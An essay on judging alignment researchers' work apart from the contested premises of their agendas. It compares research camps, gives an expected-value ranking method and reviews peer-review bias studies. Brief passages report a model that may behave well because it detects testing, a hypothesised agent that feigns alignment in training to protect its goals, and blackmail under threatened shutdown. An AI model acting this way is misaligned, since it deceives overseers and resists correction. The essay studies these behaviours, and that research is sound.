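# Separating a researcher's execution quality from the worldview behind their alignment agenda

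## Research taste, execution and the premises alignment researchers dispute

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems more capable than people. Researchers disagree about basic matters, such as how hard the problem is and whether anyone can usefully study it before dangerous systems exist. Each researcher works on an agenda, which is a set of research problems and an account of why solving them would help. These accounts conflict, so anyone who funds, hires or reviews alignment researchers will regularly meet a candidate whose agenda seems to rest on a mistake.

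Suppose a grantmaker expects advanced AI to grow out of today's large language models. An applicant proposes three years of mathematics about ideal reasoners, arguing that today's models are a poor guide to future AI. The grantmaker disagrees, but she might be wrong, and she may want to fund some work based on views she doesn't share. If she does, she still has to judge how good this applicant is. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, was in roughly this position in 2016 when it reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

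### Three things an assessor may be judging

Execution is how well a researcher carries out a chosen project, including whether the proofs are correct, the experiments sound, the writing clear and the reporting honest. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a misalignment score of 0% on one safety test, but it may have behaved well because it could tell that it was being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* recounts that researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness while the model ran, and got a score of 8%. Someone who thinks tests on current models reveal little about future ones can still see that 8% is the more believable measurement, and that a less careful team would have stopped at 0%.

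Problem choice is how well a researcher picks questions, given their assumptions about AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, expects the worst trouble to come from training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because those tasks reward gathering money and influence. Developers do little of this training so far. Hubinger therefore wants to build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known fault, and use them to look for fixes now. If he is right about the danger, the question is well chosen, because it matters and, by his account, has only just become possible to study. Someone who doubts the danger can still follow that reasoning and judge its quality.

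An assessor may also be judging the researcher's premises. A premise here is an assumption about AI or about research that an agenda's value depends on and that other competent researchers reject. A worldview is a researcher's set of connected premises. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of learning algorithm that resembles the brain's, so he studies brains. He estimates that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think instead that language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Someone in that majority could think that studying brains is sensible given Byrnes's belief, but that the belief is a serious mistake.

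The same belief can count as part of good problem choice or as a premise of the researcher's worldview, depending on how many competent people dispute it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of trained models, gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems on which it could measure progress, as Neel Nanda (2025) explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. If everyone agreed that full reverse-engineering was out of reach, this would be ordinary good problem choice. But an assessor who still has hopes for full reverse-engineering would think the team had adopted a premise she rejects.

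### What "research taste" covers

Researchers usually talk about research taste instead of using these terms. Research taste is the judgment that guides a researcher towards productive questions and methods, and researchers use the phrase in both a narrow and a wide sense.

*Research Taste Exercises* (Chris Olah, 2021) defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, advises doctoral students whose interests differ from their adviser's to move elsewhere, or to buy into the group's interests for a while and try to exercise good taste within them. The second option makes sense only if researchers can exercise taste within assumptions they have adopted from others, which is problem choice as defined above. But Olah also uses the wide sense, in which a school's taste includes what it believes, when he asks readers how their own community's taste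 has been wrong in the last few years and urges them to state the strongest version of a rival school's view. *Research Taste*, a short entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, also leans towards the wide sense. It describes taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and whether a line of inquiry is productive depends partly on whether its premises are true, since even well-chosen problems do little for alignment if they concern a kind of AI that nobody ever builds.

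The answer to the grantmaker's question depends on what "taste" means. If it means problem choice, she can credit the applicant with good taste while rejecting the agenda. If it also covers the premises, then in rejecting the agenda she has already rated the applicant's taste low, and she cannot separate the two judgments.

Two comments on OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization show the wide sense in use, and neither is about how well the team ran its experiments. The experiments tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers could outperform it, with the weaker model standing in for a human who supervises a superhuman AI. Richard Ngo, who was at OpenAI at the time, writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that the project looked unpromising to him from the start because it stayed within the concepts of mainstream machine learning. Jan Leike,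 in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), lists the same line of work among the areas where researchers have made progress measurable.

Results don't settle such disputes quickly. Olah points out that a real test of a research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste in a year. As a quicker substitute, he suggests asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. But the ratings also reflect the mentor's premises. A mentor may give an idea a 3 because it is dull or because it belongs to a school of thought the mentor rejects. Olah also quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who says he made most of his errors by listening to respected mentors and did his best work on ideas that others first called useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias. Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, counts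 the use of research taste among the tasks that he and his colleagues may not know how to evaluate reliably.

### The camps

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner or agent should work, pursued as groundwork for alignment. The best-known organization doing it was MIRI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Ngo thinks MIRI's former agent foundations team did a lot of great thinking and still does. He adds that the part of the field with most of the money and jobs is strongly sceptical of it.

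Researchers in prosaic alignment assume that developers will build advanced AI by methods much like today's, so they work on current models. Most safety teams at the large AI companies take this approach.

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained models. It overlaps with prosaic alignment but has its own aims. The interviewer Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. He also reports that Nanda, one of its founding figures, now thinks its most ambitious version is probably dead.

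### How hard alignment is

Olah drew a scale of difficulty for alignment that runs from trivial, through building the steam engine and the Apollo programme, up to P versus NP, a famously hard problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible. He finds current models pretty well aligned, but argues that they have tested only the easy part of the problem, because people can still read what the models do and see whether it is bad. At the start of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from long-task training at 20–25%, the largest of three risks he considered, and he still finds it the most concerning. In his account, enough training on long tasks produces an agent with lasting goals of its own. The agent then has a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes those goals before release. If it does, training that rewards good outcomes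 no longer corrects the underlying goals.

Leike thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable. Anthropic has one model stage tempting situations for another, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third model grades the behaviour. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal over six months of 2025, and simple additions to the training data reduced one family of failures, including blackmail, to essentially zero. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is less optimistic about the same trend, arguing that more capable models are also more aligned, but not by enough given the higher stakes.

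The two Anthropic researchers disagree less than they seem to. Leike agrees that nobody knows how to supervise a system whose actions people cannot understand. But he thinks people don't have to solve that problem themselves if they have a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, because the model can do the remaining work. Hubinger also likes this plan, but he suspects that the hard problems may arise while humans are still doing much of the work, or that aligning the automated researcher will require solving some of them.

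Some people have become more optimistic, including two described in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

If alignment is not hard, speculative research loses most of its value, and the remaining work is to keep refining the training and auditing that companies already do. If it is hard, that refinement is still necessary but does not address the main problem, and work such as interpretability, model organisms and ways of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors becomes more valuable.

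For some people, the premise even determines whether a piece of work does good or harm. Ngo observes in *Defining alignment research* that the harder people think alignment is, the more likely they are to consider most existing research useless or harmful, as MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky does. Part of the reason is that much alignment research also makes AI more capable. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. An assessor who thinks such work is harmful on balance will therefore think good execution makes the project worse.

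### Whether future systems will be continuous with current models

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the prosaic side clearly, setting out its assumptions one by one. It assumes that the current paradigm, in which learning and search exploit ever more computing power and data, will stay dominant for the foreseeable future. It also assumes that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. Progress could be smooth in this sense and still very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up AI research. These assumptions let the researchers plan for the improvements now in sight, test their methods as models get better and fix what fails, without having to be ready for an arbitrarily capable system.

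They also explain what happens if they are wrong. If the current paradigm stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans will no longer fit and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

Byrnes expects the new paradigm, mainly because the human cortex is a learning algorithm that plainly works and that nobody understands. He argues that a language model is useful early because it gets most of its power by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities from nothing, so most of that development would be over by the time it was useful at all. Byrnes guesses that such a system could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with 0–30 person-years of research, in two years at most, and that about one gaming graphics card might be enough to train human-level AI. In July 2026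 he added a note to the essay defending this part of the argument.

If continuity fails in the way Byrnes expects, tests on language models lose much of their value, and so does the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. A brain-like system good enough to help with that research would find it much easier to invent superintelligence than to align it. Preparing for brain-like AI while it still looks like a curiosity would become more valuable. If continuity holds, the kind of system Byrnes has prepared for will arrive late or never.

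This premise is easy to miss in an application. Byrnes complains that many researchers agree, when asked directly, that AI methods may change in important ways, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

### Whether theory ahead of experiment is useful

Alex Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that theory should come first. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and Altair thinks current models do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. In his view, researchers need definitions and theorems to understand facts they already have. He takes as his example Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper on computation he thinks owed little to experiment.

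Nanda's team, by contrast, measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are problems on today's models that stand in for the ones that will matter later. In a long reply to Altair, one sceptic asks more bluntly why anyone in AI safety should give money or status to mathematics that no one checks against humans or existing models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that Nanda's experimental approach has its own weakness, because a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing.

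If theory cannot usefully run ahead of experiment, agent foundations would be hit hardest, because a correct theorem about ideal agents may be respectable mathematics and still be worth almost nothing for alignment. Other theory would remain useful. The UK's AI Security Institute includes learning theory in its Alignment Project's research agenda, and researchers can use existing models to check claims about how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. If Altair is right, however, proxy tasks on current models cannot answer his questions, and a strong record on those tasks would be weak evidence that a researcher is making progress on those questions.

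Researchers who hold one of the three premises often hold the others. Someone who expects a break with current models has less reason to experiment on them and more reason to start on theory early. In a 2026 poll by the research group CaML, one respondent called reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) very dangerous, interpretability probably insufficient, and agent foundations neglected. But the premises are less closely linked than the division into camps suggests. Hubinger thinks alignment may well be very hard, yet nearly everything on his list of needed work involves experiments on language models. Altair is glad that other people run experiments on current models, because they are asking different questions.

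## Assessing work on its own assumptions

The grantmaker in the opening example thinks her applicant is wrong about AI, but she can still make a conditional assessment of his work. She assumes his premises are true, judges how good his mathematics is on that assumption, and considers later whether the premises are true.

### The steps

She first writes down the premises in words the applicant would accept. There seem to be two: that today's models are a poor guide to future AI, and that theory can usefully come before experiment. She needs to list both, because someone could accept that AI methods will change and still think the mathematics premature.

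The reviewer then accepts the application's assumptions for the sake of the assessment, along with whatever follows from them. If current models really are a poor guide to future ones, she can't mark the application down for lacking experiments on current models.

Next she asks what a good researcher would have achieved under those premises with the same time and money. This is probably the hardest step, since she has to understand an agenda she has had little reason to study. A good theorist might have found a definition that other theorists now use, proved that a popular approach cannot work, or dropped a question early after seeing why it was hopeless. She compares the applicant's record with that benchmark on both execution and problem choice, because a theorist can prove correct theorems about questions that don't matter even on his own view.

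The reviewer asks how likely the premises are only after she has rated the work on its own assumptions. If she considers her doubts about the premises earlier, she will probably count them twice, once when she rates the work and again when she discounts it for resting on an unlikely premise.

### From conditional ratings to a ranking

If all her applicants shared the same premises, she could often stop at the comparison with the benchmark. To choose between applicants whose premises conflict, she needs the probabilities as well. The expected value of a researcher's work is

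EV(r) = Σᵢ P(Wᵢ) × V(r | Wᵢ)

where W₁, W₂ and so on are worldviews, exactly one of which is true. P(Wᵢ) is the assessor's probability that a given worldview is true, and V(r | Wᵢ) is what the work of researcher r is worth if it is. She multiplies the two for each worldview and adds up the results.

The values all have to be in the same unit, such as how much the work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. To convert a rating like "excellent for a theorist" into that unit, the evaluator has to estimate how much excellent theory would help if the theorist's premises were true.

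Suppose that either alignment is hard (H) or current methods extend to advanced AI (E), but not both. A theorist T is worth 10 under H and 1 under E, while an experimenter X is worth 2 under H and 8 under E. One assessor puts the probability of H at 0.7. For her, T is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and X is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. Another assessor puts the probability of H at 0.2 and gets 2.8 for T and 6.8 for X.

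| | Worth if H | Worth if E | Expected value, P(H) = 0.7 | Expected value, P(H) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist T | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| Experimenter X | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Second theorist U | 5 | 0.5 | 3.65 | 1.4 |

If p stands for P(H), T is worth 1 + 9p and X is worth 8 − 6p. The two are equal at p = 7/15, or about 0.47, where each is worth 5.2. X ranks higher below that point, and T ranks higher above it. The assessors agree on every conditional value, so they agree on how good each researcher is. They rank the two in opposite orders only because they have different beliefs about AI.

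The second theorist, U, is worth 5 if alignment is hard and 0.5 if it isn't. T is worth more than U in both cases, so both assessors rank T above U, whatever probability they assign to alignment being hard. They could agree on which theorist to fund while still disagreeing about how much money theory should get. In this way, assessors who disagree about premises can still agree on comparisons within an agenda, though they may not agree on comparisons between agendas.

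The first assessor also rates X slightly higher than U, at 3.8 against 3.65, although she thinks U's premise is more likely to be true. She would prefer U only if her probability for H were above 5/7, about 0.71. So an assessor can favour a strong researcher from the camp she doubts over a weaker one from her own.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the second assessor counts his doubt about H twice. Because he doubts H, he rates T's work at 5 instead of 10 in the H column, and he then weights that rating by 0.2 as before. T's total comes to 1.8, although the assessor's own beliefs imply 2.8.

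### What the method misses

In the example, the assessors agree on the conditional values, but real assessors often won't. To fill in the H column, someone who doubts H has to imagine a world she thinks unlikely and estimate what theory would accomplish there, and others can dispute her model of that world. Hubinger, who favours experiments even if alignment is hard, would presumably reject a value of 2 for X. If X were worth 7 when alignment is hard, the first assessor would value T and X equally, at 7.3 each.

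More training for assessors might not remove such differences. Carole Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that reviewers within one discipline can reasonably disagree about how to interpret and apply the same criteria. If so, low agreement between their ratings is not enough to show that the ratings are arbitrary. Similarly, assessors who have granted the same premises can still reasonably disagree about how to apply the same criteria.

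Some work keeps its value when the premise behind it fails, and an assessor who judges work only as if its premise were true misses that value. The 1 for T and the 2 for X represent this remaining value, such as software that other camps can use or students who later change agendas. It can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two researchers on the same agenda. A third theorist might be worth 8 if alignment is hard and still worth 4 if it isn't, because people working on current models can use her proof-checking tools. The first assessor would then rate T above her, 7.3 to 6.8, while the second would rate her above T, 4.8 to 2.8.

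Values can also be negative, as they are for people who think much existing research does harm. Suppose X's work also speeds up dangerous AI, so that it is worth −4 if alignment is hard and still 8 if it isn't. Suppose another experimenter does the same kind of work half as well, so that it is worth −2 and 4. The first assessor's expected value is −0.4 for X and −0.2 for the weaker experimenter, so she prefers the weaker one.

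The most awkward problem is that choosing premises may be part of the skill an assessor wants to judge, and on the wide reading of research taste it plainly is. Two theorists can earn the same conditional rating although one examined the evidence for her premises and would drop them if it changed, while the other picked his up from a supervisor. The formula accounts for how likely the premises are to be true, but not for how well the researcher chose them. This may not matter much for a three-year grant with a fixed plan, but it matters a great deal for a permanent job, because the person hired will choose premises again.

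### Weinberg's internal and external criteria

Science funders were trying to separate the quality of research from its importance long before anyone funded AI alignment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made one of the best-known proposals in 1963. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, published in Physics Today, Weinberg (1964) pointed out that government money for science could not keep growing forever. Officials would have to choose between fields as different as high-energy physics and oceanography, and Weinberg wanted a scale of values for making those choices.

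Weinberg's internal criteria come from within a field and concern how well its scientists do their science. His three external criteria (technological merit, scientific merit and social merit) come from outside the field and concern why anyone else should support it. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but disagreed with Weinberg on another point.

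Conditional assessment is close to applying Weinberg's internal criteria, which specialists can use without settling what their field is worth to everyone else, just as the two assessors could agree that T is better than U. His external criteria are harder to apply to alignment. He judged a field's scientific merit largely by what it contributes to neighbouring sciences, so he could ask scientists in those fields. For agent foundations, the neighbouring fields are the other alignment camps, and many of them reject its premises, so asking them what it contributes would mostly restart the original dispute.

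### Funding panels in the humanities and social sciences

Weinberg proposed what funders ought to do, while Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, studied what reviewers do when they disagree about what good research is. The sociologists studied twelve multidisciplinary panels in five fellowship competitions. They conducted 81 interviews, 66 of them with 49 panel members and the rest with programme officers and panel chairs. Interviews typically lasted about 90 minutes and took place within a few days or weeks of the panel's meeting. The interviewers asked which proposals people had liked and disliked, how the panel reached its decisions, and what happened in controversial cases. Confidentiality rules kept them out of most meetings, but they observed three panels.

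The panelists differed a good deal in their standards. Mallard and colleagues sorted the panelists' remarks on theory and method into four styles. Panelists using the most common style, which 78% did, valued close attention to detail and kept theory in the background. Those using another, which Mallard and colleagues call positivist, valued hypotheses that evidence could disprove. More than half of the social scientists but none of the humanists used the positivist style. Even so, almost every panelist thought that the process had been fair and had picked the best proposals.

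Panelists said that fair review meant judging each proposal by the standards of its own field, a rule Mallard and colleagues call cognitive contextualization. One anthropologist rated a political scientist's proposal highly because it included an enormous amount of fieldwork for a political scientist. She would have rated it lower if an anthropologist had written it. A programme officer described looking for panelists who could tell good proposals from weaker ones in both cultural studies and political science.

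This closely resembles conditional assessment, and it suggests that reviewers at least recognise it as the fair approach. It is weaker evidence that they succeed, because the study relies mainly on panelists' accounts of themselves and measures whether they thought the process was fair. They could have thought so even if their own standards had influenced the ratings.

Some of the tolerance was also just reviewers keeping quiet. One political scientist said he had trouble seeing the merit of history proposals and tended to "shut up on the history ones". In 31 of the 49 cases, panelists used only one style to describe their evaluations, which fits this explanation better than the idea that reviewers moved easily between standards. A panel can cope with silent members as long as someone else on it knows the field, but a grantmaker deciding alone has nobody to defer to.

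The rule broke down in three cases, one of which bears on contested conditional values. A geographer had written that she would "measure" certain changes. An economist on the panel objected that she had no method for measuring them, and insisted that he was holding her to her own standards. A historian thought she meant a qualitative assessment, which would make the economist's standard the wrong one. Both reviewers were trying to judge the proposal on its own terms, but they disagreed about what those terms were. They had seven minutes for the proposal and could not settle the question. The panel funded it, though the historian doubted it would have done so if he hadn't "thrown a fit".

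Another dispute was over whose field a proposal belonged to. A political theorist defended a philosophy proposal that several colleagues attacked as too general. One of them said she normally deferred to experts in the applicant's field, but this applicant had stepped out of his field and into hers. The programme officer had to call a vote, which was highly unusual.

Alignment researchers are more like this second group than like historians and economists who leave each other alone. They see themselves as working on one problem, and most feel entitled to an opinion on how to solve it. Mallard and colleagues wondered whether the rule would hold on panels within a single discipline, where more members can claim expertise. They had arranged to study such panels at the US National Science Foundation, but its lawyers refused them access.

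The grantmaker also has a harder task than the anthropologist, who could accept political scientists' custom of doing less fieldwork without thinking that their field rests on a factual error. The grantmaker has to grant her applicant's premises about how AI will develop, which she thinks are wrong.

### Importance and rigor at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its reviewers score the importance of most research proposals separately from their rigor and feasibility. Until January 2025, reviewers scored these proposals on five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* groups the criteria into three factors. Reviewers score importance (Factor 1) and rigor and feasibility (Factor 2) each from 1, the best, to 9. For expertise and resources (Factor 3), they record only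 whether these are sufficient for the project. NIH (2023) explained that it wanted to simplify reviewing and reduce the influence of applicants' reputations. Reviewers began using the framework in summer 2025, according to NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026).

In its reviewer guide, NIH (2025) asks reviewers to judge a project's importance by what the field would gain if the team completed it successfully. In its training slides, NIH (2025) tells reviewers who are judging the research plan to assume that the necessary expertise and resources are in place. Reviewers therefore set aside doubts about the plan when they score importance, and doubts about the team when they score the plan.

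NIH reviewers, however, are not asked to grant the applicant's premises. Under Factor 1 they also judge whether the scientific background justifies the study, so a well-founded premise is in effect part of a good proposal. A reviewer who held the grantmaker's view of AI would mark the theorist down on this factor, in keeping with NIH's instructions.

That mark would then limit the overall score. NIH tells reviewers that the overall score can be no better than the score for importance, and that they must not average the two factors. NIH reasons that a strong method cannot make an unimportant project important. If the sceptical reviewer gave the theorist a 6 for importance, the best possible overall score would be 6, even for flawless mathematics. The theorist would do better under the expected-value formula, which gives some weight to a 20% chance that the theorist is right.

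NIH introduced the cap because method had dominated the old scores. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013 and found that scores for approach and significance were strongly correlated. Among the applications that panels discussed, a one-point difference in the approach score was associated with a 7.6-point difference in the overall score, compared with 3.4 points for significance. The overall score ran from 10 to 90.

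The gap has since narrowed. Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reported results from the first round under the new framework (n = 31,432), which scores overall impact from 1 to 9. A one-point difference in rigor was associated with a 0.54-point difference in the overall score, and a one-point difference in importance with 0.47. (These labels follow the official numbering of the factors, which the text beside Reed's table reverses.) On the same scale, the old figures were 0.76 for approach and 0.34 for significance.

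Importance counts for more than it did, but it does not yet seem to be the primary driver of the overall score, as NIH's *Reviewer Guide* calls it. It is harder to tell whether reviewers obey the cap. The weights are close to half and half, which is what averaging would produce, and NIH forbids averaging. But reviewers who always gave the worse of the two scores would obey the cap, and many such reviewers could produce similar weights.

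None of this shows whether reviewers keep the two judgments separate. The weights describe how the factor scores relate to the overall score, but a low opinion of the method could already have lowered the score for importance. Reed does not report the correlation between the two factors. Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) had no scores from the new framework, and in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals* they used proposals from 2014 to 2016 to explore what one of its changes might do.

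Their comparison of the old and new criteria does show that the conditional wording predates the new criteria. Reviewers under the old system also had to judge significance assuming the project would achieve its aims. One NIH institute assured applicants, on an advice page called *Scoring & Summary Statements*, that doubts about success would not affect the significance score, but it also conceded there that reviewers don't score strictly by the criteria.

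An experiment under the old system supports this. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 605 experienced reviewers score proposals from short written summaries. Each reviewer read one summary of an outstanding proposal and one of another proposal with a planted weakness. The weakness was randomly assigned to the approach, the investigator or both. The description of the project's significance stayed the same, so the significance score should have too.

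Reviewers' significance scores varied with where the weakness was. Higher scores are worse, and the average was 1.94 when only the investigator was weak, 2.27 when only the approach was weak and 2.41 when both were. With about 200 reviewers for each version, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between 1.94 and 2.27. The effect on significance was fairly small, though. Moving the weakness from the investigator to the approach worsened the approach score by 1.89 points and the significance score by 0.33, about a sixth as much.

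Reviewing from a summary may make the leak larger or smaller than reviewing a full proposal would. Separate scores may still be worth having because they may make reviewers more consistent. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* recounts that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Robyn Dawes, who served on an NIH committee in 1995, found reviewers more consistent when they rated several criteria separately than when they gave one overall rating. NIH officials reacted very badly to the result.

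The reverse effect is more worrying for the grantmaker. She already doubts that the theorist's work matters, and that doubt may lower her opinion of his proofs. Schmaling and Gallo planted weaknesses in the method and the investigator but not in the project's importance, so she can't use their experiment to estimate how large this effect would be.

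## Experiments on reviewers who disagree with a study's results

The grantmaker doubts the assumptions behind a piece of work, but psychologists have more often studied the doubt readers feel when a study's results contradict their beliefs. They have repeatedly found an "agreement effect", where people tend to rate a study's quality higher when its results match their beliefs. If people who assess alignment research are prone to this effect, they may rate a rival camp's methods lower partly because they disagree with its conclusions.

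### Identical methods with opposite results

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis, a journal that energetically promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists recommended rewarding children for classroom work. Critics had recently argued that this backfires, because a child who wins prizes for doing puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop.

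The manuscript described a fictitious experiment testing the criticism. One group of preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles over four weeks, another group had the same puzzles without prizes, and a third had no access to them. After a six-week break, all the children could play with the puzzles without reward.

Every referee got the same introduction and methods section, which an associate editor of the journal had approved. In one version the rewarded children later did better than those who had played without prizes, as a behaviourist would expect. In another version Mahoney swapped the labels on the two curves, so that the rewarded children did worse. A third version had no results. The last two versions had ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one and as contradicting it in the other. Mahoney assigned the versions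 at random and got 67 reviews back.

The table gives the average scores, from 0 (worst) to 6 (best), and the share of referees who noticed an error in the manuscript.

| | Congenial results | Uncongenial results | No results | Ambiguous, favourable discussion | Ambiguous, unfavourable discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
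| Data presentation | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Noticed the error | 25% | 71.4% | 35.7% | 53.8% | 28.6% |

Referees considered the topic relevant regardless of the results, but they rated the same methodology 4.2 when the results agreed with their views and 2.4 when the results contradicted them. One referee who saw agreeable results called the paper "a very fine study", while another who saw contrary results said it had so many problems that it was hard to know where to begin.

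The error was accidental. The methods section described eight children in three equal groups, which is impossible, and the tables showed twelve children. Of the referees who read results that fit their views, 25% pointed this out, compared with 71.4% of those who read results that contradicted their views. This finding is especially useful because missing a real error is a mistake, whereas a low rating for methodology might be a matter of taste.

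Among referees who read either clear-cut version, ratings of the methodology and recommendations on publication correlated at .94, so an editor who has the recommendation learns almost nothing more from the methodology score. Mahoney could not tell which judgment influenced the other, and suggested that a general impression of the paper may have affected both.

But the groups were very small. Judging from the percentages, 3 of 12 referees noticed the error in the congenial version and 10 of 14 in the uncongenial one. If one more referee of the congenial version had noticed it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. In the ambiguous versions, more referees noticed the error when the discussion favoured their view than when it opposed it. This is the reverse of what an agreement effect predicts, which also suggests that chance may have mattered a lot.

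The evidence on methodology scores is weaker than the 1.8-point gap suggests. A test across all five groups found no significant difference (F(4,58) = 1.35). Mahoney's preplanned comparison between congenial and uncongenial results was only just significant (t = 2.06, p < .05). The paper's confidence interval is centered on the t value, apparently by mistake. Centered on the actual difference, it would run from about 0.1 to 3.5 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

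Mahoney also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them. If some of them had doubts about rewards, that would probably have weakened the effect, so it does not account for the result. A more serious problem is that ambiguous results lowered the methodology scores about as much as results that contradicted the referees' presumed beliefs. Referees may mark down the methods whenever results disappoint them, even if the results do not contradict their beliefs.

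### Experiments that measured or created beliefs

Jonathan Koehler (1993) created participants' beliefs instead of inferring them. His first study used 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. According to MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler gave the students weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them studies with high- or low-quality evidence. The students rated studies more favourably when the findings agreed with the beliefs he had given them, and the effect was stronger for students with strong beliefs. Because the issues were invented, loyalty to a school of thought cannot explain the result.

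Koehler's second study surveyed experts who had argued about extrasensory perception for years. Respondents judged a hypothetical telepathy experiment in which a sender tries to transmit an image to a receiver elsewhere. Koehler varied the quality of the experiment's design, such as its randomisation and use of blind judges, and whether it found evidence of telepathy. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post on the study, he sent the materials to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and about 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied, answering nine questions on seven-point scales.

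Both groups gave better ratings to experiments that supported their own side. MacCoun reports that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased than parapsychologists. The low response rates are another reason for caution, since people who answer such a survey may care unusually strongly about the dispute.

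In both studies the agreement effect was larger for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A specific question leaves less room for a general impression to affect the answer. Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, reports Koehler's explanation that scientists assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings and become sceptical when they don't.

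Kaplan saw something similar in interviews with ten undergraduates who had taken a statistics course. None of them brought up experimental design when discussing two medical studies with believable results, but they did when discussing a study of extrasensory perception, which had found an effect with film clips but not with still pictures. Students who didn't believe in telepathy complained that the receivers had only four targets to choose from. Two who did believe in it blamed the failure with still pictures on inexperienced receivers. Ten students are too few to estimate how common this is.

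Larger studies support the general finding. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's result before reading the report. Participants whose predictions matched the result rated the study's methodology more highly. MacCoun describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and colleagues gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared different states, and the other compared states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied which design produced which result. Participants preferred whichever study supported their view, regardless of its design.

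MacCoun found that later researchers reproduced the effect reliably among people with extreme views but had difficulty doing so among people with moderate ones. Lord and colleagues also reported that both sides became more extreme after reading the mixed evidence, but MacCoun judged the support for that claim weak. Several later studies found such polarisation only when people described their own change of opinion. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a 2019 lecture, argues more broadly that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for harmful biases and often rely on artificial experiments. This criticism applies to much of the work above, though less to Mahoney's, because his referees thought they were reviewing a real submission.

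### Preference for positive results

Reviewers may also prefer studies that find an effect to studies that find none, whatever they believed beforehand. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested for this bias in 2010 with an invented clinical trial. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read versions that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version, and they gave its methods section a higher average score, 8.24 against 7.53, although the section was identical in both. The trial also contained deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 of them in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*.

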